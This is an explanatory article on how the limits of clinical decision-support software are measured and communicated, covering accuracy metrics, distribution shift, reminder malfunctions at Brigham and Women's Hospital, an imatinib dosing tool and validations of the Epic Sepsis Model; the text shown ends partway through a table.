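# The limits of medical decision-support algorithms: how developers find them and tell clinicians

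## What it means for a decision-support algorithm to have limits

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician an assessment, alert or recommendation about a particular patient. Such systems date back to the 1970s, when they were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other systems and were rarely used outside academic settings (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, 2020). Many now run inside the electronic health record. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had a record system with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Each of these systems gives good answers only under some conditions, and clinicians need to know what those conditions are.

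The simplest systems follow rules that people write. For example, a warning appears if a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Other systems learn from examples. Developers collect data on many past patients and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those outcomes. The worked example in *SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, is a model that uses health records to estimate the risk that a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) will have a flare-up within 12 months. Image classifiers learn the same way from pictures. *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) describes a free prototype of the same name that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of 14 findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. A language model takes in text and produces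 text, as AI Consult does when it reviews visits in Kenyan clinics.

A pharmacist can read an allergy rule and see what it leaves out, but nobody can find a trained model's limits by reading its parameters. Developers have to look for those limits by testing the model, so they need ways to count its errors.

### How to count errors

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Most models produce a score, and people set the cut-off above which the system flags a patient. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

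A clinician who is looking at a flag wants a different figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alert's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends partly on how common the condition is. Consider a hypothetical alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, used on a ward of 1,000 patients. If 20% have the condition, the alert flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 well ones, so its PPV is 160 out of 240, or 67%. If only 2% have the condition, the same alert flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 well ones, so its PPV falls to 16 out of 114, or 14%.

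The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the software is used in a new setting, but they often change. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity at a fixed cut-off ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

*Évaluation des solutions fondées sur l'apprentissage machine en santé* (Antoniou and Mamdani, 2021) lists another common measure for yes-or-no outcomes, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a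 model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk will turn out to have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would stay the same.

Both measures can get worse when a model is used in a different place or period from the one it was developed in. Developers check for this by external validation, which means testing the system on patients from places or periods they did not use to build it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give examples in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. A model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. A cardiovascular risk model lost its calibration over the years, probably because more people took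 statins. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. Hospitals encountered it with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose accuracy varied from one site to another.

### Domain coverage and robustness

A system's domain coverage is the range of patients, conditions, settings and inputs its developers built and tested it for. Its robustness is how well it stays accurate when inputs or circumstances change in ways that should not alter the answer.

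An invented patient, Marta, seen at two ages, shows the difference. Her hospital uses a score for the risk of kidney injury that was developed using data from adults. One input is creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. Marta arrives at age six with a creatinine of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre. That value is ordinary for an adult but high for a six-year-old, who has much less muscle. Her score still comes out low. This is a failure of coverage, because the input was correct and the software ran as its developers intended, but their data included no children.

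At forty, Marta returns with healthy kidneys and again a creatinine of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre. The laboratory now reports in micromoles per litre, so the software receives the figure 80, treats it as milligrams per decilitre, and produces a score that rises sharply. This is a failure of robustness, because Marta is now the kind of patient the developers had in mind and only the unit has changed. The two failures also need different repairs. To be safe for the six-year-old, the score needs data from children or a block on its use for them, while a check on units would protect the adult.

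Real systems show the same sensitivity to things that shouldn't matter. Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers tested a commercial melanoma classifier on the same skin lesions before and after someone drew on the skin with a surgical marker. Its specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking. When Cohen and colleagues moved Chester from their own computers to a web browser, the browser shrank the X-rays slightly differently. On 20 test images, the predictions changed by 3% on average and by up to 20%.

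Researchers use the word robustness loosely. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight concepts of robustness in 274 studies. These range from handling missing data to withstanding deliberate attacks, and one is performance on new populations and care settings. Many researchers would therefore call both of Marta's scores robustness failures. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviews language-model tests from January 2023 to September 2025. It excludes studies that had no comparison for their results, which is sensible because measuring robustness means comparing performance before and after a change.

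Coverage is easier to write down than robustness. The *SMART* example limits its COPD model to adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of recorded history, and it explicitly excludes children. Few manufacturers are as specific. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, read the intended-use statements of 139 radiology products on the European market. Only 29 specified the patient population, and only 24 specified the setting.

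### Inherent and implementation failures

Marta's second score could be blamed on the developers, who wrote no check on units, or on the hospital, which connected a new laboratory feed without converting the values. An inherent failure comes from the algorithm itself, including its training data or design, and can occur even when a hospital has installed it correctly. An implementation failure comes from how people connect, configure or maintain the system, or fit it into clinical work.

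The QRISK2 incident is a clear case of an implementation failure. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British GPs could run it inside SystmOne, TPP's record system. In April 2016 TPP found errors in the way SystmOne mapped the codes in a patient's record to the calculator's inputs. An account in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, put the start of the problem as far back as 2009. GPs who cleared the form and typed the data in by hand got correct scores, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online, so the fault lay in the connection between the records and the calculator, not in the formula. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the possible scale in its title. The British regulator, the MHRA, said that the errors could have pushed scores up or down, and judged the overall risk to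 the affected patients to be low.

An error often comes from both implementation and design. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied models that predict death in intensive care. The models' accuracy fell suddenly when the unit changed its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, because the new software recorded even identical measurements differently. The models' design made the drop worse, because they used the old software's raw entries as inputs. When the researchers combined those entries into broader clinical quantities, the largest loss of AUROC between 2002 and 2012 shrank from 0.29 to 0.06.

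The distinction matters mostly because it affects who has to act. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* proposes that vendors disclose how they deal with robustness, and that hospitals be responsible for installation and regular quality checks. In a case like the intensive-care models, neither party could have found the whole problem alone, because the vendor does not know when the hospital will change its software and the hospital does not know which details of the data the model relies on.

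### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift concerns whole bodies of data. A single input unlike those on which developers built the system is an out-of-distribution input. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sort such inputs into three kinds:

- Inputs that have nothing to do with the task, such as a wrist X-ray that someone submits to a chest X-ray model.
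- Inputs of the right sort that someone prepared wrongly, such as a blurred chest X-ray, or one from the side when the model expects a view from the front.
- Correct inputs that the training data happened to leave out, such as a chest X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training set.

Mistakes as crude as the wrist X-ray do occur. In eye screening, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays can end up among the retinal images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a newer benchmark, describes earlier tests in nearly the same terms: altered images, unseen diseases and wrong organs. The categories can overlap. Cao and colleagues group children's chest X-rays with the wrongly prepared images, but a well-taken X-ray of a child fits the description of omitted data at least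 as well.

They also tested how well software can pick out each kind. In one experiment, the familiar images were frontal chest X-rays, and the researchers held back four findings (enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung) to serve as unseen diseases. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, so a guess would be right half the time. Many methods coped adequately with unrelated images and wrong views. On the held-back diseases, no method did significantly better than guessing, and a second experiment with side views gave the same result. The methods date from 2020, but the task is hard because an X-ray with a collapsed lung looks, in most respects, like any other chest X-ray. A clinician would notice a wrist X-ray at a glance, so the software was weakest at detecting the unfamiliar images that clinicians most need help with.

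Without such a detector, a model still outputs an answer when the input is unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes systems "confidently continuing to make erroneous predictions" on such inputs. This happens partly because of how a typical classifier calculates confidence. It computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the only answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the classifier will label even a photograph of a cat as one or the other. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so an unfamiliar input that produces a large gap gets a high confidence. With two answers, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%.

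*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the gaps between raw scores can grow without limit in ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line function within each. If an input *x* is multiplied by an ever larger number *α*, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between two raw scores is *α* times a constant, plus another constant, so for almost every *x* the confidence in one answer approaches 100% as *α* grows. The proof does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but the software sets no such maximum on laboratory values. A creatinine of 80, when the training values were near 1, is a step toward the large inputs that the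 proof describes.

Other evidence points to a less extreme kind of error. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant value, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This may be no safer in medicine. If 5% of the training patients had a disease, the best such guess is a 5% risk, which would look reassuring to a clinician.

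### Where the boundary lies

A system's failure boundary is the set of conditions beyond which its error rate is no longer acceptable for its intended use. Testing can establish the error rate, but someone has to decide what is acceptable. The invented alert with a PPV of 14% raises about six false alarms for each true one. A hospital may well accept that if the alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient again, but should not if it starts a drug with serious side effects. Treatment cut-offs rest on the same kind of judgement. GPs in England use a 10% risk on QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, as the threshold when deciding whether to start a statin, according to the University of Manchester's *GP model used to calculate risk of cardiovascular disease could be misleading* (2019).

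Developers can also let a system abstain, which means it withholds its output when it classifies a case as unsuitable. The sepsis alert COMPOSER can do this. The answer rate is the share of cases for which such a system does give an output. Chester contains a second network that tries to redraw each X-ray. The redrawing tends to be poor when the image is unlike the training images, and if it differs from the original by more than a cut-off, Chester makes no prediction. Cohen and colleagues tried this on X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, many of which were classified as unfamiliar. As they tightened the cut-off, the model became more accurate on the images that remained, but fewer images remained. The experiment shows how many more cases go unanswered for each gain in accuracy, but it cannot settle how many unanswered cases a clinic should accept.

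How clinicians respond to the software matters for that decision. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that were not useful, so a cut-off that should catch more patients may catch fewer in practice. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the case oneself. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Preliminary studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it. Developers cannot predict either effect from the software's error rate alone, so they have to measure how clinicians perform with it.

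## Reminders and dosing software that fail on changed codes or wrong inputs

A rule that any pharmacist could read may still stop working, because it depends on codes, lists and services that other people maintain. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four faults in the reminders of a record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had built itself. The researchers could read the source code and logs of every reminder and interview the developers. In all four cases, the medical reasoning behind the rule was sound, but its implementation failed.

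### Four faults at one hospital

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heartbeat that often makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital's reminder suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued, but those who started it later had the new code and never triggered one. For the first year the fault had no visible effect, because the rule ignored anyone with less than a year on the drug. After that the reminders dwindled as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and new patients started. Adam Wright came across the fault in February 2013 while demonstrating the system, when the reminder failed to appear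 for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

The team then graphed how often each of the 201 active reminders had fired over the years. One reminder, which suggested a blood lead test for two-year-olds, had stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The reminder stopped because someone had added two conditions to its rule, one on sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values counted. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so no child could meet the rule. The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. The change log that staff kept by hand showed no edit since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained.

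The other two faults produced too many reminders. During a software upgrade, developers added a command to stop variable names from clashing. They didn't expect it to affect reminders, but the system began to show reminders for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed many reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

The last fault affected a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The reminder got its list of antiplatelet drugs from a separate service. After that service's server restarted, a database error left the list empty, so the reminder fired for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin.

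| Reminder | How long the fault lasted | Who noticed it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test on amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher, by chance | 9,774 missing (23,519 fired, 33,293 expected) |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | Researchers, from a graph, after it had ended | 176,708 missing |
| All reminders, after the upgrade | A few days | Many users, immediately | 859,182 extra (1,240,017 fired, 380,835 expected) |
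| Antiplatelet drug | 19 days | Users, almost immediately | 69,592 extra (94,343 fired, 24,751 expected) |

These figures are counts of reminders. The number of patients is much smaller, because the system could produce the same reminder several times in one visit. Wright and colleagues did not work out how many children went without a lead test, so the harm is unknown.

### Why a missing reminder is hard to notice

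The lead reminder stopped completely, yet no user seems to have reported it in 850 days. A clinician can tell that a mammogram reminder for a baby boy is wrong, but when a reminder is missing, the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who needs nothing. Clinicians would notice the gap only if they remembered that the test was due, and the hospital installed the reminder because people forget. Automation bias makes them even less likely to notice.

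Hospitals nevertheless rely mostly on users to find faults. Wright and colleagues used a professional mailing list to survey chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at US healthcare organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had malfunctions at least once a year. Twenty-four said they had found malfunctions through user reports and 14 through their own use of the system, but only nine through ongoing testing and six through reviews of performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

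The survey was small, and people who had run into trouble may have been more likely to respond. But respondents could only count faults they knew about, so they probably undercounted missing alerts. The researchers also found that users at the Brigham often knew of a malfunction when the developers and safety leaders did not, so even an obvious fault can persist if reports go to the wrong place. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology*, a scoping review, also describes detection as depending mainly on clinicians' reports, which often come long after the problem began.

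### Tracking how often an alert fires

Counting how often a reminder fires can reveal faults that no single clinician can see. To estimate the effects in the table, Wright and colleagues fitted a straight line to each reminder's daily counts from the days when it worked normally, adjusting for weekends, when far fewer reminders fire. They used the line to predict how many reminders should have fired during the fault, and compared that with the number that did.

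A hospital could use the same idea to detect a fault while it is under way. Suppose a reminder fires an average of 610 times a week, with a standard deviation of 25, and the hospital investigates any week that falls 75 firings, or three standard deviations, short. If a bad edit disables the rule, the count drops to zero and the hospital knows within a week. If a changed code instead removes another 1% of the expected firings each week, much as happened with amiodarone, the shortfall is 6 in the first week and 12 in the second, and it does not pass 75 until the thirteenth. Thirteen weeks is slow, but the amiodarone fault lasted more than three years.

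The expected count has to come from a period before the fault. If the hospital recalculated it every month from recent weeks, the expected number would fall with the actual number and the alarm might never go off. Wright and colleagues recommend live monitoring but did not test it. Their own task was easier, because they already knew when each fault had begun and ended. Firings can also fall for reasons other than a fault, such as doctors prescribing less amiodarone, so someone still has to investigate.

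Test patients can reveal a rule that was wrong from the day it went live, which counting reminders cannot do because there is no earlier period when the rule worked to compare against. Wright and colleagues recommend testing all existing rules, as well as the one being changed, after any edit or major upgrade. This would probably have caught the broken lead reminder. To catch a changed drug code, staff would need to re-enter the test patients, because an old test patient on amiodarone would have kept the code 40 and triggered the reminder as usual.

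Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar causes in other organisations and across record systems: updated codes, faults during upgrades, problems when staff moved rules between computing environments, and rules that people had designed or built wrongly. A 2024 scoping review gathered 130 malfunctions of rule-based systems from 28 articles and added three causes to the existing classification: organisational policy, hardware errors and the source of the data. Only 29 of the 130 reports described a possible effect on patient care, so much less is known about how often these failures harm patients than about why they happen.

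The lists behind a rule can be wrong as well as out of date. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults, including false and missing alerts, that involved the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not act on the whole body. A rule that treats an eye drop like a tablet may warn of an interaction that will not happen, or fail to alert because the patient seems to be taking a drug already.

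### How dosing software turns a blood level into a dose

In the Brigham cases, the patient data were mostly right, but the rules or the systems behind them had gone wrong. A dosing program has the opposite problem when its calculation is correct but someone enters the wrong sampling time. Tucuxi-CDSS, an open-source research tool not certified for clinical use, is designed to look for such errors before it recommends a dose. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

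The program starts from a population model, which describes how a typical patient absorbs and clears a drug and how widely patients differ. Its developers tested it with imatinib, a cancer drug. They aimed for a trough (the drug level just before the next dose) of 1,100 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), ideally 1,500. In their model, a typical patient clears the drug from 11 litres of plasma an hour. Clearance varies between patients by about 33%, and a measured level differs from the true one by about 34%.

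When a blood result arrives, the program looks for the clearance and other values that best explain it. It chooses the values that maximise this product:

(how common the values are among patients) × (how likely the measured level is, given those values)

If the result is well below the prediction for a typical patient, the estimate therefore moves only part of the way towards it, because some of the gap may be measurement error. The program then predicts the trough for each permitted dose and interval, rejects any that fall outside the target range, and gives the others a score:

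Score = 1 − [(log predicted − log target) ÷ (½ log upper limit − ½ log lower limit)]²

A prediction exactly on target scores 1, and one at the edge of the range scores about 0. The program recommends the dose with the highest score.

### What the program checks and what the clinician sees

People write the program's checks by hand in a configuration file for each drug. Most patient characteristics have two limits. If a model is valid up to the age of 80, for example, a hospital might set a soft limit at 82 and a hard limit at 110. Above the soft limit, the program calculates a dose and adds a warning. Above the hard limit, it reports an error because the age is probably a typing mistake. If a required value is missing, the program substitutes a default, usually the population median, and warns the clinician.

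It also checks that doses are within the permitted range and that the sample was not taken before treatment began or more than five half-lives after the last dose. It compares the measured level with the levels the model predicts across the population. A result between the 10th and 90th percentiles passes, one outside that range produces a warning, and one outside the 1st to 99th percentiles produces a stronger warning. COMPOSER, the sepsis alert, uses a statistical test for unfamiliar patients instead of hand-written limits like these.

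Rigamonti and colleagues show a report for a fictitious patient on 450 mg of imatinib a day. The left column has warnings that the patient's sex is missing and that the weight exceeds the model's limit, and the right column has a warning that one sample was taken at an unsuitable time after the dose. Despite these warnings, the program recommends a single loading dose of 600 mg followed by 400 mg every 12 hours, which would raise the daily dose by 78%. The right column includes this recommendation and a justification for it.

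The developers deliberately had the program calculate a dose and show a warning. They argue that if it refused to calculate, clinicians would have to improvise for the patients who differ most from the model's population, and that without a warning they would trust the result too much. This is reasonable, but it depends on clinicians reading the warning. The developers concede that the warning is easy to miss when it is in a different part of the report from the dose, and they plan to put the two together.

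### A test with deliberate errors

*Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imatinib* (Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2026) compared the program with a pharmacist who heads a drug-monitoring unit, using 60 simulated patients. Thirty-six cases contained a data error, such as dates in the wrong order, a wrongly copied dose or a sample with the wrong timing. The pharmacist knew there might be errors, but not which ones or how many.

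The program had a sensitivity of 53% for errors and a specificity of 83%, against 45% and 100% for the pharmacist. The researchers exaggerated the difference in sensitivity by counting six unconventional samples as valid for the program and invalid for the pharmacist. Without those six, the program detected 19 of the 36 errors and the pharmacist 18, as calculated from the percentages.

The program and the pharmacist differed far more in their dosing recommendations. The program changed the dose in 51 cases and the pharmacist in 20. At the start, 13 of the 60 patients had a true trough within the target range. After the program's recommendations 33 did, and after the pharmacist's, 22. However, the program moved four patients out of the range, while the pharmacist moved none. A fifth patient drifted out under both, without any change of dose. Three underdosed patients ended up overdosed on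 the pharmacist's advice, and two on the program's.

An invented patient shows how an unnoticed error can do this. He takes 400 mg once a day and has a true trough of 1,400 ng/mL, which is within the range. The laboratory measures it accurately, but someone records the sample as taken two hours after a dose. A simplified calculation with the study's model gives these results:

- A typical patient would have a level of about 1,970 two hours after the dose, so 1,400 looks low. The program infers that he clears the drug quickly and puts his trough at about 920.
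- If the permitted doses are 400, 600 and 800 mg once a day, it recommends 600 mg, for which it predicts a trough of about 1,380.
- His real trough rises to 2,100, above the upper limit.
- He gets no warning about the level, because the 10th percentile two hours after a dose is about 1,100.

With the correct sampling time, the program would have estimated a trough of roughly 1,300 and kept him on 400 mg.

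One of the four simulated patients did have a trough sample with this kind of wrong label. Another had a sample wrongly marked as taken after the drug reached a steady level, and a third had a rounded sampling time. Rigamonti and colleagues attribute all four cases to errors that the checks missed, but the fourth patient's data were correct. That patient's sample was taken soon after a dose and recorded as such, and Pétermann and colleagues class it as valid for the program. They also point out that other patients with the same kinds of error came to no harm, which suggests that chance played a part. Measurement error is so large that one blood sample can mislead the program even when it is recorded correctly.

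### Does catching half the errors make the program safer?

Rigamonti and colleagues conclude from these cases that a program which catches most errors and "acts confidently upon the remainder" is not clearly safer than one that catches none and acts timidly. The risk depends on how many errors the program catches, how often it acts on the ones it misses, and how large a change it makes. The pharmacist missed about as many errors as the program but changed far fewer doses, so fewer of the missed errors could affect a patient.

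Being too cautious about changing doses also has a drawback, because patients with too little imatinib in their blood benefit less from it. In this test the program's more active approach did better overall, bringing 25 patients into the target range compared with the pharmacist's 10. The developers add that the four patients' new levels, though off target, were still in a range that people generally tolerate.

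That result depends heavily on how many patients start off target. The program brought 25 of 47 off-target patients into the range (53%) and pushed 4 of 13 on-target patients out of it (31%). If those rates held elsewhere and gains and losses counted equally, they would balance in a clinic where about 63% of patients were already on target. Above that percentage, leaving every dose unchanged would be better. This estimate is very rough because the 31% rate comes from only 13 patients, but the result might not carry over to a clinic with well-controlled patients.

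The test also favoured the program in some ways. The same population model generated the patients and calculated the doses, so the model's assumptions about them were always correct, which might not be true for real people. Only one pharmacist took part, working through 60 cases in a spreadsheet. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that clinicians followed every recommendation, so the program's warnings could not prevent a bad dose.

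Pétermann and colleagues suggest that a hospital could catch more errors by narrowing the accepted range to the 20th to 80th percentiles. This would by definition flag about 40% of correct samples from ordinary patients, twice as many as now, and could cause alert fatigue. It would still miss the invented patient, because the 20th percentile two hours after a dose is about 1,350. The developers instead want to build a separate error-detection module that uses more than percentiles, and to show how uncertain each predicted level is.

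For now, the developers rely on the clinician as the final safeguard. That safeguard is weakest where the dosing program could be most useful. They first designed the program for tuberculosis treatment in Tanzania, where few specialists are available to question a dose. A clinician there would see no warning about an error that the program missed. A study in Tanzania is under way but has not yet reported any results for patients.

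## The Epic Sepsis Model: one score, different accuracy in each hospital

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which they did not build. Its developer, Epic, sells electronic health record systems and gives full details of the model only to customers, whereas staff at the Brigham could open any reminder and read its rule. To know how well the score works on its own patients, a hospital has to measure it, and the hospitals that have done so got very different results.

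Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a government estimate that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. The score is meant to identify patients with sepsis earlier than their doctors would otherwise have acted.

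### How the two versions work

Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on data such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Each hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert.

Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

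Risk = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)]

Here each *x* is an input and each *b* is a weight. "Penalised" means the training procedure discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns. Epic set the weights using 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and every hospital received the same weights.

Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110, that leads to a number. Training adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines their numbers into a score. Trees can represent combinations, such as a fast pulse that matters more when blood pressure is low, whereas a weighted sum includes them only if someone adds them by hand.

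Hospitals can also tune version 2 on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England. Epic set the model's design and its list of inputs. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own data and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. Two hospitals that run version 2 may therefore have different models, and the same score can mean different things in each.

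As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to figures from Epic in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### What Michigan found in version 1

The best-known test of version 1 is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

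At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. In 183 of those 843, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and they accounted for about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's further argument that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. The second point is fair, but the choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor results, because a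 higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of septic stays, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also recommended the threshold of six, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested version 1 in Houston.

### Who counts as having sepsis, and from when

Michigan's result differed from Epic's partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. No single test can confirm that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply criteria to the records afterwards. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. Epic had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria from Medicare and the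 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can make the model appear to predict sepsis when a doctor already suspects an infection. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the order raises the score. At 6 pm the patient's kidneys begin to fail and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the time of onset will credit the model with almost four hours' warning, even though the doctor ordered treatment before the score rose.

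The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which tested for this in 77,000 adults. Dutta and colleagues report that version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62 overall in that study, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers used only the scores from before treatment began. In the two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had started, and that the median warning time was zero minutes.

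*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, a newer definition that Epic said did not exist when it developed version 1. Version 2 also seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues in 2026 counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. The results at Mass General Brigham were less consistent. Leaving out scores from after the antibiotic or culture orders did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3, but leaving out those from after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

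The choice of sepsis definition changes a model's measured accuracy even when its scores are identical. Dutta and colleagues ran their locally trained model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the output, and compared the scores with three definitions. The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main criteria | Main use | Septic encounters | AUROC | PPV |
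|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) with worsening organ function | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, the model had the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, because fewer than half as many encounters met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing its AUROC with a published one unless both are based on the same definition.

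Under Sepsis-3, patients count as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, so a study that uses this definition cannot show whether the score finds the cases that doctors miss entirely.

### Version 2 in four health systems

In the largest test of version 2, Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of septic encounters.

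| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
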